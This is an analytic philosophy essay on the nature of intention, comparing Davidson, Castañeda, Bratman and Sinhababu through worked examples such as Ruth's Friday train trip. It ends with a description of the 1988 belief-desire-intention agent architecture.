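According to *Weak Wills* in the London Review of Books, five papers in the 1985 volume discuss Davidson's treatment of intention, and Davidson replies to each at the end of the book. Hossein Khani's *Davidson on Pure Intending* quotes two remarks from these replies that bear on the bookstore example. In one, Davidson withdraws his earlier claim that nobody can pick out a particular future action. Ruth can pick out her boarding of the first train on Friday as easily as something she did yesterday, so her judgement needn't be about a kind of act. This simplifies the account, but the man in the bookstore example can pick out each of his two possible visits precisely and still find them equally attractive.

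In the other remark, Davidson repeats that what a person intends must be consistent with what she believes, but adds that this "merely reduces the number of alternatives" and doesn't help her to select one. That seems right, and it means she has to select by judging which alternative is most desirable. In the bookstore case, the man's reasons give him no basis for judging one option more desirable than another.

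Perhaps deciding can itself produce the missing preference. In *A Solution for Buridan's Ass* (2016), Chislenko defends views that tie action to what the agent sees as good against the problem of equal options. One possible defence is that a man who needs to choose can find some outside ground for preferring one option. He might toss a coin and come to prefer whichever store the toss selects. Coins do help people decide, but this man must first let heads stand for A rather than B, and he has no better reason for that than he had for choosing A in the first place.

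He also probably doesn't end up preferring A. If he thought A strictly better, he should be willing to pay at least a penny to go there rather than to B. Many people who have just picked one of two equal options would say they don't care. They can also switch without learning anything new, which would be strange if switching meant revising a judgement about which was better.

Treating intention as a judgement also subjects it to the standards for belief. As *The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass* (2017) notes, philosophers commonly hold that it is never rational to believe one proposition rather than another without stronger reason to do so. If that holds for judgements of value, a man with no stronger reason to favour A can't rationally judge it better, and on the strict reading can't rationally intend to go there. The paper attributes the apparent contrast between belief and practice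 to a difference between rational intentions and rational actions. So it might be rational for the ass to start eating one bale even if reason doesn't support intending to eat that one rather than the other. This distinction would be less useful to someone choosing on Monday which friend to visit on Friday, because she needs an intention several days before she acts.

Ulatowski replies to Bratman's diagnosis by arguing that Davidson never restricts what may go into an all-out judgement. The judgement should take account of all the agent's relevant beliefs and desires, and plans may be among these. In Davidson's terms, Ruth's plans could be among the reasons for her all-things-considered judgement, and so could influence the all-out judgement she draws from it. This is a fair correction to any suggestion that Davidson's agents can't take plans into account. For example, if the man has already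 arranged to meet someone outside A, he has a good reason to judge A better.

But the reply helps only once the man has a plan, and Bratman asked how he could settle on A in the first place. The reply also makes the plan one more consideration to weigh. If he has picked A but arranged nothing, it is hard to see why picking it should make A more desirable.

Ulatowski agrees that Davidson's theory doesn't solve the problem of equal options, but he thinks Bratman's doesn't either, because settling on A doesn't show that A is the right choice. He imagines Colleen, who plans to buy the bottle of Pepsi in the left-hand row of a shop's refrigerator but finds three rows where she expected two. He says that if she can abandon her plan at that point, it was useless to make it. This conclusion seems hasty, because the plan to buy a drink got her to the shop, and she didn't need to choose a row in advance.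 Bratman also doesn't have to show that one of two equal options is the right one. He only needs to claim that a person may reasonably settle on either, which Davidson can't allow if intending requires judging one of them strictly better.

The objection from agglomeration therefore matters less than the objection about choosing between two equally good options. Davidson can answer the first by requiring the agent to judge her chosen option strictly better, but that requirement produces the second, which none of these replies removes. The second objection wouldn't arise if the content of an intention weren't a judgement about desirability. McDowell proposes something like this in *What is the content of an intention in action?* (2010), arguing that the proper way to express an intention in acting is to state what one is doing. A man walking into one of two equally good bookstores can say "I'm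 going to this one" without having judged it better than the other.

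## Castañeda on the content of intentions, 1975 to 1983

In *Thinking and Doing* (1975), published before Davidson's "Intending", Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that what a person intends, which he called a practition, differs in kind from what she believes. On his theory, the content of an intention isn't a judgement about desirability.

### Forecasts, intentions and commands

A guest who says "I will leave at noon" may be making a prediction based on her habits or announcing a decision. For Castañeda, the prediction expresses a proposition and the decision expresses the practition "I to leave at noon". Both concern the same person and act, but according to Kapitan (1984), in *Castañeda's Dystopia*, they connect the two differently, and neither form of connection reduces to the other. Unlike a proposition, a practition is neither true nor false, and people can endorse it but not believe it.

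Practitions can also concern other people. If the host tells the guest to leave at noon, the content of the command is "you to leave at noon". Sumner (1975) explains in *Catching Up With Castañeda* that orders, advice and pleas to do the same thing share a core of this kind, which Castañeda calls a prescription. A guest who accepts the command can then endorse the matching first-person practition, which Castañeda calls an intention. In his vocabulary, an intention is therefore what someone intends, not her state of intending it.

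Intentions are in the first person, so Ruth can intend to ask her neighbour to feed the cat, but she can't intend the neighbour's feeding it. Rapaport's *Prolegomena to a Study of Hector-Neri Castañeda's Influence on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 1991 passage in which the computer scientist Martha Pollack uses this point. She imagines planning to borrow lunch money from Steve when he passes her office. Her plan depends on his passing, but she can only expect him to pass, because that is his action.

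In *Castañeda's Theory of Thought and Action*, first published in 1983, Bratman (1999) describes Castañeda as treating intending and believing as the same attitude, endorsement, with different contents. To believe that it will rain is to endorse the proposition that it will rain, and to intend to run is to endorse "I to run". This view differs from that of Davidson, who identified intending with an all-out judgement, and from that of philosophers who count intending as a kind of belief about what one will do.

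Like McDowell's later proposal, the theory also avoids the problem of the two bookstores, because "I to stop at A" contains no comparison.

### Reasoning from a practition

Suppose Ruth can reach her friend on Friday only by the nine o'clock train. Her reasoning about means might go like this:

1. I to visit my friend on Friday. (practition)
2. I will visit my friend on Friday only if I take the nine o'clock train. (proposition)
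3. So, I to take the nine o'clock train. (practition)

Ruth gets premise 2 from a timetable and could believe it without thinking of travelling. Her decision is in premise 1. If she replaces premise 1 with the forecast "I will visit my friend on Friday", she can conclude that she will be on the train, but this is only another forecast and doesn't settle what she is to do. Castañeda therefore denies that a practition follows from the proposition that someone will carry it out, or that the proposition follows from the practition.

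Castañeda did allow some practical conclusions without a practical premise. In his logic, "It isn't raining" implies "Not both: it is raining and I to take an umbrella". This counts as a practition because part of it is one, though nobody could act on it. More importantly, he holds that "I ought, everything considered, to leave" is a proposition and yet implies "I to leave". The Argentine logician Carlos Alchourrón, in *Prescripciones y normas*, replies that it can't be a proposition and also have this implication. If the speaker is only reporting what the practitions people have adopted require, nothing follows about what to do. If "I to leave" does follow, the speaker was already endorsing it. This seems right, and it means that a useful practical conclusion still needs a practical premise.

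Bruce Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, thinks the special contents are unnecessary. He is "utterly confident" that nobody's actual premises or conclusions have the form "I to do A", and he thinks they have the form "I will do A" instead. The most plausible values for such statements, in his view, are realised and unrealised. An intention is realised exactly when the corresponding forecast is true, so ordinary logic covers Ruth's inference. Aune also denies that commands are conclusions of reasoning. If Mary orders Tom to write an essay, she is carrying out an intention she has already reached, just as she might carry out an intention to wink by winking.

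Aune's account is simpler than Castañeda's, but it makes the difference between premise 1 and a forecast harder to explain. If both have their positive value in exactly the same circumstances, a move from the forecast "I'm going to be late, knowing me" to an intention to be late preserves that value, so Aune would have to rule it out on other grounds.

He also points out a limit on deduction that affects both accounts. If either a coach or the train would get Ruth there, her premises imply only that she is to take one or the other. She may have good reasons for preferring the train, but taking it is still a choice rather than a deduction. Most of Ruth's questions on Tuesday are of this sort.

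### Legitimacy

A valid inference from true premises has a true conclusion. Practitions aren't true or false, so Castañeda holds that valid practical inferences preserve a different value, which he calls legitimacy.

As Kapitan sets out the definition, a practition is necessarily legitimate if four things together imply that the agent performs the act: the relevant facts about some agents' situation at a given time, the laws of nature, the facts about which ends the agents have, and the propositions that they achieve those ends. In Ruth's case, the facts about the trains and the proposition that she visits her friend on Friday together imply that she takes the nine o'clock train. "Ruth to take the nine o'clock train" is therefore necessarily legitimate, and it remains so even if she oversleeps and misses the train.

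Her end leaves many other things open, such as where she sits. If she endorses "I to sit by the window" and none of the agents endorses the opposite, that practition is legitimate too, but not necessarily legitimate. If endorsements don't settle the matter either, legitimacy depends on what she actually does. This last clause lets Castañeda assign a value even to practitions that nobody has thought about.

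So far, legitimacy is relative to a particular set of ends. Stealing a neighbour's apple might be legitimate relative to someone's hunger but not relative to other things she wants. A person deciding what to do needs to know which ends matter most, so Castañeda adds an "absolute context", which includes everything the agent wants and the ends of the people she cares about, with each person's ends ranked by importance. Where these ends conflict, one imagines each person revising her ends until they fit together, while changing as little as possible near the top of each ranking. To endorse a practition is to take it to be legitimate in such a context. To do this, Ruth only has to assume that a survey of these ends would turn up no reason against going.

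Castañeda distinguishes legitimacy from justification, though the two are easy to confuse. His earlier term for "legitimate" was "Justified", which he changed at the suggestion of the philosopher Keith Lehrer. In *Imperative Designated Values* (Castañeda, 1982), a chapter of *Thinking and Doing*, he answers a reviewer who had objected that Peter may have a duty to tell the truth although nobody would be justified in ordering him to, since gentle persuasion would work better. Castañeda agrees that the order would be a mistake, but says "Peter to tell the truth" can still be legitimate, just as a sentence can be true when it would be tactless to say it.

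A more serious difficulty is that the definition treats some side effects like means. Castañeda had hoped to keep them apart by distinguishing practitions from propositions. Suppose John ought to help Peter even though John will kill him next week. It shouldn't follow that John ought to kill Peter, and in Castañeda's logic it doesn't, because the helping is something John is to do, while the killing is only something that will happen. Alchourrón shows that the definition of legitimacy brings this conclusion back, because legitimacy depends on which propositions follow from the agents' ends and circumstances. If these imply that John kills Peter, then "John to kill Peter" is necessarily legitimate.

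The same problem arises in ordinary planning. If Ruth's front door is so loud that leaving for the train is certain to wake her neighbour, then "I to wake the neighbour" has the same standing as "I to take the train". Castañeda did recognise the difference between intended and merely expected results when he wrote about action. Bratman reports his view that a person can intentionally bring about something she does not intend, if she expects it to result from something she does intend.

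### Adopted ends and current ends

Castañeda gives earlier decisions a role in reasoning that Davidson's 1963 account didn't. In a 1990 paper that Rapaport quotes, Bratman names *Thinking and Doing* as the best representative of work that emphasises "prior intentions as inputs into practical reasoning". For example, on Tuesday Ruth can start from the intention "I to visit my friend on Friday" and work out the steps needed to carry it out, without going back to the wants and beliefs that led her to it.

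But legitimacy depends on the ends people have at a particular time. When Ruth hears about the concert on Wednesday, her ranking on that day is the relevant one. Her ends still require her to take the train if she ranks the visit first, but not if she now ranks the concert above it. Her decision on Monday makes no difference. The rule about changing as little as possible doesn't help, because it protects the ends she now ranks highest, which needn't be the ones she adopted first.

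Castañeda allows that people can continue to have ends they aren't thinking about. He holds that someone who keeps her citizenship thereby subscribes to all her country's laws, a claim Sumner singles out for criticism. Ruth's end might likewise remain until she withdraws it. But, as with Davidson's lasting all-out judgement, this persistence gives her no reason to turn down the concert. Her later reasoning therefore depends on an adopted end only while she still holds it.

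The requirement that ends fit together has similar limits. Bratman's demand for strong consistency requires Ruth's plans to be consistent with her beliefs, so if she thinks the trains are running, she can rationally intend to travel even though the company has cancelled them. Castañeda judges whether people can carry out what they have adopted by what is true of their situation, so a cancellation that Ruth hasn't heard about can disrupt the context her reasoning relies on.

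Castañeda can avoid this by leaving the cancellation out of the facts, and he did something similar with an example from the Peruvian philosopher Francisco Miró Quesada. Peruvian law required all 21-year-olds to do military service, but some didn't. If that fact goes into the context, the facts conflict with the law and nobody has the duty, so Castañeda leaves it out. Alchourrón objects that this requires knowing who has which duties before choosing the facts that are supposed to determine them.

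### Bratman's challenge and Castañeda's reply

Bratman's 1983 paper challenges Castañeda's "basic conception of practical thinking", on which people take one attitude, endorsement, towards two kinds of content, propositions and practitions. In a sentence that Rapaport quotes, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque later described the paper as objecting that the connections needed between propositions and practitions may not be derivable.

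Ruth's inference about the train needs a connection of this kind. Its first premise and its conclusion concern what she is to do, while its second premise connects her visiting her friend with her taking the train. Since Castañeda denies that "I to visit" implies "I will visit", she can't use the first premise to apply the second. The conclusion would follow if she replaced the second premise with "If I to visit my friend, then I to take the train", but she would still need some principle for getting from the timetable to that new premise.

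The definition of legitimacy supports her conclusion because it adds the proposition that she visits her friend to the facts about the trains. But Alchourrón shows that the definition also makes "If I will visit my friend, then I to visit my friend" and its converse legitimate in every context. Each practition is then logically equivalent to the proposition that someone carries it out, although Castañeda's theory depends on the two being different.

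Castañeda replied to Bratman in the same volume. Kapitan reports that the reply redefines legitimacy to accommodate some of Bratman's points. In the new definition, a context consists of a group of agents, the practitions they have at least partly adopted, and the actions they regard as open to them. A practition is legitimate if the adopted practitions and some true propositions together imply it. If they imply neither the practition nor its negation, it is legitimate if the agent performs the act.

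The new definition is closer to the way Ruth reasons because her intention is now one of the premises. Before, the context contained only the fact that she had the end. But in the bare form Kapitan gives, the definition doesn't supply the missing connection between end and means. "I to visit my friend" and the timetable imply "I to take the train" only if some principle already links them. Without such a principle, the practition's legitimacy depends on whether she catches the train. If she oversleeps, it isn't legitimate, even though taking the train was the only means to her end.

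Castañeda could try to supply the link with a true proposition that she ought to take the train, but this would be circular because he makes the truth of such propositions depend on legitimacy. Alchourrón finds the same circularity in a similar definition that he builds from *Thinking and Doing*. Applying the definition requires already knowing what practitions imply, so it can't explain why practical inferences are valid.

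### The contented slaves

Kapitan's own objection is about the ends themselves. He imagines a society of Masters and Slaves in which everyone is content. The Slaves' education has taught them that they deserve no better, and they don't want the freedom, schooling or property they lack. One Slave, Harmonious, is clever and charismatic, and every Wednesday he dusts his master's library. If he read the books, he would come to want a just society and would very probably bring one about. But he doesn't want to read them, and nobody else wants him to.

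"Harmonious, do not read the books" is then necessarily legitimate, even in a context that includes every member of the society. Castañeda also holds that someone ought to do something, everything considered, when the matching practition is necessarily legitimate in the absolute context. So Harmonious would act wrongly if he read the books.

Castañeda could answer that legitimacy is a technical value for logic and was never meant as moral approval. That answer works for the practition itself, which records only what these people's ends require, but not for the claim about what Harmonious ought to do, because Castañeda uses legitimacy to settle when such claims are true. The 1983 definition doesn't help, since the practition remains necessarily legitimate under it. Counting more people's ends wouldn't help either, because in Kapitan's example everyone's ends already count.

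## Bratman's planning theory, 1981 to 1987

Bratman's complaints about Davidson and Castañeda both concern what a person does with an intention once she has one. He had begun to work out his own account in "Intention and Means-End Reasoning" (1981), published in the *Philosophical Review*. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he lists it first among several papers arguing that intentions are distinct states of mind that don't reduce to clusters of desires and beliefs. His book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) builds on these papers and treats intentions as parts of larger plans.

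### Why the strongest desire isn't an intention

Bratman's book gives an example against the view that people intend whatever they most want to do. Sinhababu (2013) quotes it in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* in order to answer it. A man wants to go to the Tanner library at noon more than he wants to do anything else, but he may still be seriously considering taking the afternoon off for a concert. At noon, he may start deliberating again instead of going. If he intends to go, he has stopped asking whether to go, and he will normally set off at noon.

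The difference also affects how he thinks about means. If he intends to go to the library, he will look up the buses and settle on one. If he only wants to go, he may check the timetable to help him decide whether to go, but he doesn't need to pick a bus. Likewise, Ruth hadn't yet decided on Sunday to take her trip, even if it was already what she wanted most, so she hadn't overlooked anything if she went to bed that night without knowing who would feed the cat. But if she has decided to go and still doesn't know on Thursday night, her planning has gone wrong.

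Adding a belief to the desire doesn't obviously help. Tolvanen (2019), in *Intentions in tension*, reports Bratman's view that someone may believe he will do what he most wants and still not regard the matter as settled. Alfred Mele gives the example of a mother with a severe fear of open places who is more strongly motivated to miss her son's wedding than to attend it, and who expects to miss it. But she is getting professional help in the hope of overcoming the fear in time, and Mele says she hasn't settled on missing the wedding. Tolvanen replies that she may most want to attend without the fear, in which case her strongest desire isn't to stay at home. That is a reasonable reading of her motives, but it doesn't help with the man at the library, who has no hidden stronger desire and hasn't made up his mind.

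Other philosophers, including Gilbert Harman, thought that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. The course notes *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* summarise their argument from means-end reasoning, which is that people who intend to do something often plan other things using the fact that they will do it as a premise. Bratman says that his 1981 paper sketched a different explanation of how intentions enter into reasoning. He needed one because he thinks people can intend to do things without believing that they will. For example, a cyclist may plan to stop at a bookstore on the way home while knowing that he tends to ride past on "automatic pilot".

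In the 1987 theory, an intention differs from an ordinary desire in three ways. It controls conduct, so if Ruth intends to leave on Friday, she will at least try to leave when she sees that it is time. A desire is only a "potential influencer" of what she does. An intention also resists reconsideration, so she doesn't reopen the question every time she thinks about Friday. Finally, it guides her means-end reasoning by leading her to look for ways of carrying it out and keeping her from forming conflicting intentions. These features support each other. Ruth can sensibly spend Tuesday working out how to get to the station only if she won't reconsider the trip on Wednesday and her plan will lead her to leave on Friday.

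### From a partial plan to a fuller one

On Monday evening, Ruth plans to take a train to her friend's city on Friday, but she hasn't chosen which train. Bratman calls such plans partial, because they settle some things and leave the rest for later. He requires only that a plan be at least as detailed as the planner believes is now necessary for carrying it out. If the rail company requires passengers to reserve seats by Wednesday night, Ruth has until then to choose a train.

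Suppose four trains run on Friday, at 7.15, 9.40, 11.10 and 18.00, and each takes three hours. Ruth already plans to see her dentist at 8.00 that day and to cook dinner for her friend at 19.00.

Her partial plan first gives her the problem of how to get there, which determines which options are relevant. The four trains are relevant because each would get her there, but buying a new coat is not, however much she would like one.

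Her other plans then rule out some of the relevant options. The 7.15 leaves before her dental appointment, and the 18.00 arrives at nine, two hours after she means to serve dinner. Both are inadmissible, as the afternoon limousine was when Bratman planned his flight home. She rules them out without comparing them with the other trains. The 7.15 may be the cheapest of the four at £20, but she never asks whether the saving would be worth moving her appointment.

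That leaves the 9.40 at £60 and the 11.10 at £35. She starts to weigh her desires and beliefs in the ordinary way only at this point. The earlier train would give her an extra hour and a half with her friend, but she decides to take the later one and save £25.

Her plan for Friday now runs from the dentist at eight to the 11.10 train and then to dinner at seven. This fuller plan creates new problems, because she has to get from the dentist to the station with a suitcase and buy food either before she leaves or after she arrives at ten past two. She handles these in the same way, and her choice of train now helps to rule out options. If a shop near her flat doesn't open until eleven, she can't use it.

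Without a filter, Ruth would have to compare 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations of four trains, five dental appointment times and three dinner times. With her plans in place, she compared two trains. But her plans may have ruled out the best combination, which could be to take the 7.15 and see the dentist on Thursday. A step-by-step optimiser with unlimited time would find that combination, but Ruth won't unless something prompts her to reconsider the appointment.

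Sometimes the filter removes every option. If the 7.15 and the 18.00 were the only trains, Ruth could work out from her plans that she had to give up the appointment, the dinner or the trip, but not which one.

### Consistency, coherence and the case for them

Each stage of Ruth's reasoning depends on one of two demands. Means-end coherence turns a partial plan into a problem. If she intends an end and believes she must intend some means to achieve it, she must intend the means or give up the end. Strong consistency requires that she could carry out all her intentions together if her beliefs were true, so her existing plans rule out some options.

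Bratman contrasts strong consistency with a weaker kind, which requires only that the plans don't contradict each other. Suppose Ruth intends to leave the dentist at nine and catch a train at ten past. These plans don't contradict each other, but she believes the station is half an hour away, so they aren't strongly consistent.

Desires don't have to meet either demand. A man can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper without being at fault, even if he can't do both. Ruth can want to learn Italian for years without taking any steps towards it, but she would be at fault if she intended to learn it and did nothing. Bratman adds that someone who notices that her intentions clash normally tries to revise them.

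Means-end coherence also has limits. Bratman imagines a skilled basketball player who intends to take a jump shot and knows that this involves stopping on his left foot. He doesn't have to form a separate intention about his foot, because people plan at a level of detail that suits their skills. Means-end coherence doesn't require agents to work out how to produce expected side effects either. Someone who intends to run a marathon may expect to wear down his shoes, but he doesn't work out how to do it. But if he intends to be at the track by nine, he does work out how to get there.

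Bratman can therefore explain the case of Ruth's noisy front door better than Castañeda can, since Castañeda's definition of legitimacy gave waking the neighbour the same standing as taking the train. On Bratman's view, Ruth expects to wake the neighbour but doesn't intend to, because the expectation plays no part in her planning. If somebody oiled the hinges, she wouldn't look for another way to wake him.

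Bratman's argument for the two demands is pragmatic, based on people's limited time and their need to coordinate. He calls the ability to settle on plans in advance a "universal means" because it helps people pursue almost any goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention adds that planning ahead lets people decide before circumstances can distort their judgement. Ruth's plans also help her coordinate with herself and with her friend. On Thursday she can buy food for Friday's dinner because she expects to be there to cook it, and her friend can arrange to meet the right train.

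An agent's plans bring these benefits only if they are consistent with each other and with her beliefs, and if she fills in enough detail in time. Planning to be in two places at once, for example, would not help her coordinate her actions. Bratman concludes that the rationale for these demands is their "long-run contribution to getting what we (rationally) want".

An objection similar to the charge of plan-worship applies here. If two of Ruth's intentions conflict but the conflict will never do harm, the value of a general habit of avoiding conflicts doesn't by itself give her a reason to remove this one. The Stanford entry calls this "rational irrationality", meaning that it would be sensible for her to have a habit that on this occasion makes her do something she has no reason to do. If Bratman replied that the habit's benefits do give her a reason each time, he would risk bootstrapping,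 in which merely deciding on something helps to justify it. He later argued that consistency and coherence also allow people to govern their own lives, which he considers valuable apart from its results. That goes beyond his original argument, which supports the demands for consistency and coherence only as good general policies.

### The linked video games

The demand for strong consistency leads Bratman to conclude that someone can try to do something, and do it intentionally, without intending to do it. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he uses three versions of a video game to argue against what he calls the Simple View, which many philosophers have assumed and which holds that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it.

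In the first version, the player has to guide a missile into a target. He is skilled, but the game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed. He hits the target in just the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. On the Simple View, he also intended to hit it, which seems acceptable.

In the second version, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, and he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so if he intended to hit either, he intended to hit both.

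In the third version, he knows that the two games are linked. If he is about to hit both targets simultaneously, both machines shut down. He gets a reward for hitting either one, and he decides that playing both games is worth the risk of a shutdown. Again he hits target 1. The argument then runs:

1. He hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 was the same, so he intended to hit that too.
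4. He knew he couldn't hit both, so these intentions would break the demand for strong consistency and he would be irrational.
5. But it was perfectly reasonable for him to play both games.
6. So the Simple View is false.

An example with invented numbers shows why step 5 is plausible. Suppose each shot has a 30% chance of being on target, whatever happens to the other. If he plays one game, he has a 30% chance of the reward. If he plays both, he wins when exactly one shot is on target, which has a 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% chance of happening. Playing both is better whenever each shot's chance of being on target is below 50%.

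Bratman considers several replies. One is that the demand for consistency applies only to plans for the future. He answers that a person may have planned in the morning to play these games, and that the plan still coordinates his day once he starts to play. Another reply is that the reward gives the player good reason to have inconsistent intentions. Bratman answers that the player can get the same chance of the reward by trying to hit each target, whether or not he intends to hit each.

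A third reply is that he intentionally hits only "one of the targets". That would be right if he had fired a single gun at two targets close together. But in the linked games he guides each missile by watching its target, and he stops when he sees that he has hit target 1 in particular.

Bratman suggests that the player may intend to try for each target, or to hit each one if he can. Bratman says that hitting target 1 is within the "motivational potential" of such an intention, meaning that the player can hit it intentionally while carrying the intention out. He admits that this phrase is only a placeholder for a fuller theory that would explain when that happens.

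The example also shows that someone can pursue a goal with all her skill without the commitment that a plan involves, which constrains later reasoning by ruling out competing options. If the player intended to hit target 1, he would treat shooting at target 2 as inadmissible, because it could shut down the machines. He doesn't rule it out, although he is trying as hard as he can to hit target 1.

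Hugh McCann objected in 1991 that Bratman ends up with too many states that resemble intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Bratman has to say that the player "endeavours" to hit target 1, guided by a desire, without intending to hit it. Bratman also has to say that the phrase "with the intention of hitting target 1" is ambiguous, since the player does seem to move the controls with that intention. One alternative is to count these guiding desires as intentions. This preserves the Simple View and makes the demand for consistency a presumption that other considerations can outweigh, as the player's better chance of a reward does here.

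Bratman's own pragmatic argument gives this alternative some support. If people should keep their intentions consistent because doing so helps them coordinate, there seems to be no reason to demand consistency where inconsistency does no harm and improves their chances. But the alternative makes "intention" a poorer guide to what people will do next. If Ruth intends to take the 11.10 in Bratman's sense, we can expect her to turn down anything that would make her miss it. But she may also be trying to do something that would make her miss it if she intends to take it only in the way the player intends to hit target 1.

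Other philosophers, including Holton, compare the player's attitude to partial belief. A person can be 50% confident that a coin will land heads and 50% confident that it will land tails without contradicting herself. Perhaps the player likewise partly intends to hit each target. Ruth might have partial intentions if she reserved seats on both a coach and a train, meaning to use whichever was running. This description seems natural and keeps a connection between trying and intending, but it leaves Bratman's main distinction in place, because Ruth's partial intention to take the train doesn't stop her from reserving a seat on the coach, whereas a full intention normally would.

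### Sinhababu's reduction

Sinhababu thinks that Bratman has described real features of human planning but that desires and beliefs can explain all of them. On his account, it is enough for Ruth to intend to see her friend on Friday that:

1. she wants to see her friend;
2. she believes that Friday morning will come and that boarding a train then would make seeing her friend more likely;
3. if she came to believe that Friday morning had arrived, this desire and belief would make her start boarding a train without any further practical reasoning.

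Sinhababu measures the force of a motive by multiplying the strength of the desire by how much the action would raise the chance of satisfying it. If Ruth's desire has a strength of 10 and boarding the train would raise her chance of seeing her friend from 0 to 0.9, the force is 9. She will board only if this force is greater than any force against boarding. Sinhababu offers this as an account of how human intentions work, and he accepts that artificial intelligences could have intentions made of something else.

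Sinhababu finds it easy to explain how intentions control conduct, because desires move people to act when combined with suitable beliefs. Tolvanen objects that a man can have the desire and the belief without regarding the matter as settled. That objection works against simpler accounts, but Sinhababu's third condition excludes the man at the library, because he would start deliberating again at noon. A defender of Bratman might say that this condition brings in what is in dispute, since being ready to act without further deliberation is much of what Bratman means by being settled. Sinhababu can answer that he has added only a fact about how the desire and belief would behave, not a third state of mind.

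Sinhababu thinks there is little to explain about why people don't constantly reconsider their intentions, since they don't constantly reconsider their beliefs either. He rejects Michael Ridge's proposal that someone who intends to act also wants not to deliberate further. Such a desire would make her watch her thoughts for signs of deliberation, and people who have made up their minds rarely do this.

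Sinhababu also denies that intentions are always as stable as Bratman suggests. In his example, Susie has decided to leave Robert and knows exactly how he will plead with her. She learns nothing new when she sees him, but the sight of him strengthens her desire to stay, and she changes her mind. Tolvanen replies that Bratman said only that intentions resist reconsideration, not that they are irrevocable. He also thinks Sinhababu needs to explain what holds a desire and belief together when the desire alone would change. If the pair is stable as a unit, it is hard to see how it differs from an intention as Bratman describes it.

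Sinhababu attributes the filter to people's beliefs about what they will do. He imagines Mike, who has no wish at eight in the morning to visit the library but believes that by noon he will intend to go. Mike won't make other plans for noon, just as he won't plan to issue a papal bull at noon if he doesn't believe he will be Pope. Ruth can likewise turn down lunch with her brother because she believes she will be in another city.

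The cyclist who may ride past the bookstore is harder for this explanation to handle, since he doesn't believe that he will stop. If a friend suggests meeting across town at the time he plans to be in the store, he may well say that he has other plans. Sinhababu holds that firmer beliefs exclude conflicting intentions more firmly, so he could predict that the cyclist will be easier to persuade than Ruth. That may be true of some forgetful people, but a man who knows he is forgetful can also be determined about his plans, and may write himself a note. Tolvanen similarly complains that Sinhababu doesn't explain what keeps intentions consistent in the rare cases where people lack the belief that they will act.

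Means-end reasoning fits the reduction better. Desires direct attention towards whatever might satisfy them. Someone may know enough to work out how to enter his house without a key, but he puts the facts together only when he is locked out. On election night, a candidate's supporters calculate how many votes she needs from the remaining districts, though they can no longer affect the result. So a desire to see her friend could easily set Ruth thinking about trains.

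This explains why Ruth thinks about means, but not why she would be at fault if she never settled on any. The election supporters aren't making a mistake if they stop counting and go to bed. Sinhababu says he isn't giving an account of what makes action rational, so his theory could be right about Ruth's psychology and still leave open whether means-end coherence and strong consistency are genuine demands.

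### Two equally attractive routes

Equally desired options are a harder test of the reduction, because they remove any difference in strength of desire. *Motivational Ties and Doing What One Most Wants* presents another form of the puzzle Davidson faced over the two bookstores, using two identical copies of a book that someone wants to buy.

In Bratman's 1987 version, as Tolvanen describes it, a driver can reach San Francisco by Route 101 or Route 280 and finds them equally attractive. He chooses 101, which requires a right turn at Page Mill Road. Bratman thinks that when the driver gets there, he can turn right because of his earlier decision. If he had to consult his desires and beliefs again, he would be undecided again, because they favour neither route.

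On Sinhababu's account, an exact tie seems to leave the driver without an intention to take either route, because neither motive outweighs the other. Sinhababu discusses a near-tie instead, in which Tanya goes to the bar intending to order vodka, changes to tequila on the way, and then changes back. Small shifts in her desires change her intention, and her belief about what she will order changes with it. This is a believable account of choosing a drink.

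It is less believable for someone choosing which of two friends to visit. Suppose Ruth's desires to visit them are equally strong on average but vary a little from day to day. Each morning, either desire is equally likely to be stronger, regardless of which was stronger the day before. If her intention follows the stronger desire, the chance that she keeps Monday's choice every morning from Tuesday to Friday is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Most people in her position would surely keep to their choice more often than that.

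Sinhababu could explain the steadiness by adding other desires. Once Ruth has chosen a train and arranged for someone to feed the cat, she may want to avoid the trouble of starting again, and even a slight desire to avoid it would be enough to break a tie. Her belief that she will visit the first friend can't explain the steadiness, because on his account that belief changes when her intention does. The added desires probably explain much of why people keep to such choices, but they don't explain why Ruth would start making arrangements for one friend in particular on Monday night, when she could still change her mind without any trouble.

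Bratman has to explain what is wrong with changing one's mind when doing so does no harm. According to Tolvanen, Bratman holds that if a driver has decided to take Route 101 to San Francisco, that intention alone makes it irrational for him to turn towards Route 280. That seems too strong for a single harmless change, since he gets to San Francisco just as well. It is more plausible that he would be at fault if he did this regularly, because nobody, including himself, could then plan around his decisions.

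Ties also show why the reasons for an end can't by themselves determine which means to take. Ruth has equally good reasons to visit either friend, so she seems to have equally good reasons to buy either ticket. White argues that theories that derive reasons for the means directly from the reasons for the end go wrong when someone has several permissible options. Once Ruth has picked a friend to visit, buying a ticket to the other city would be a mistake, even though her reasons for going there are as good as before.

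## Computer agents built to keep their plans, 1988 to the 2020s

One of Bratman's arguments for planning is that people have little time to think. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) points out that computers have the same problem. Most AI planning programs of the period worked out a whole plan before carrying out any of it, and assumed that the world would not change in the meantime. Decision theorists explained how to choose among options, but they took the options as given and usually ignored the time that choosing takes. The paper proposes using an agent's existing plans to limit how much more reasoning the agent has to do.

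### The parts of the 1988 architecture

They described a design in outline, not a finished program. The agent has beliefs, desires, a library of recipes for doing things, and a separate store of plans it has adopted. A recipe for changing a picture tube can sit in the library whether or not the agent intends to change one. Five components work on these stores:

- The means-end reasoner takes a partial plan and proposes ways of filling it in. It may run at any time, but it must run once the plan is in danger of lacking a step the agent believes necessary.
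- The opportunity analyser proposes options when the agent notices a change around it. These options needn't serve any end the agent already has.
- The compatibility filter checks each proposed option against the agent's plans and stops those that conflict with them.
- The override mechanism runs alongside the filter and contains a set of conditions. If a conflicting option meets one of them, the option gets through anyway, and the intention it conflicts with comes up for reconsideration.
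- Deliberation weighs the remaining options and produces a new intention, which joins the agent's plans.

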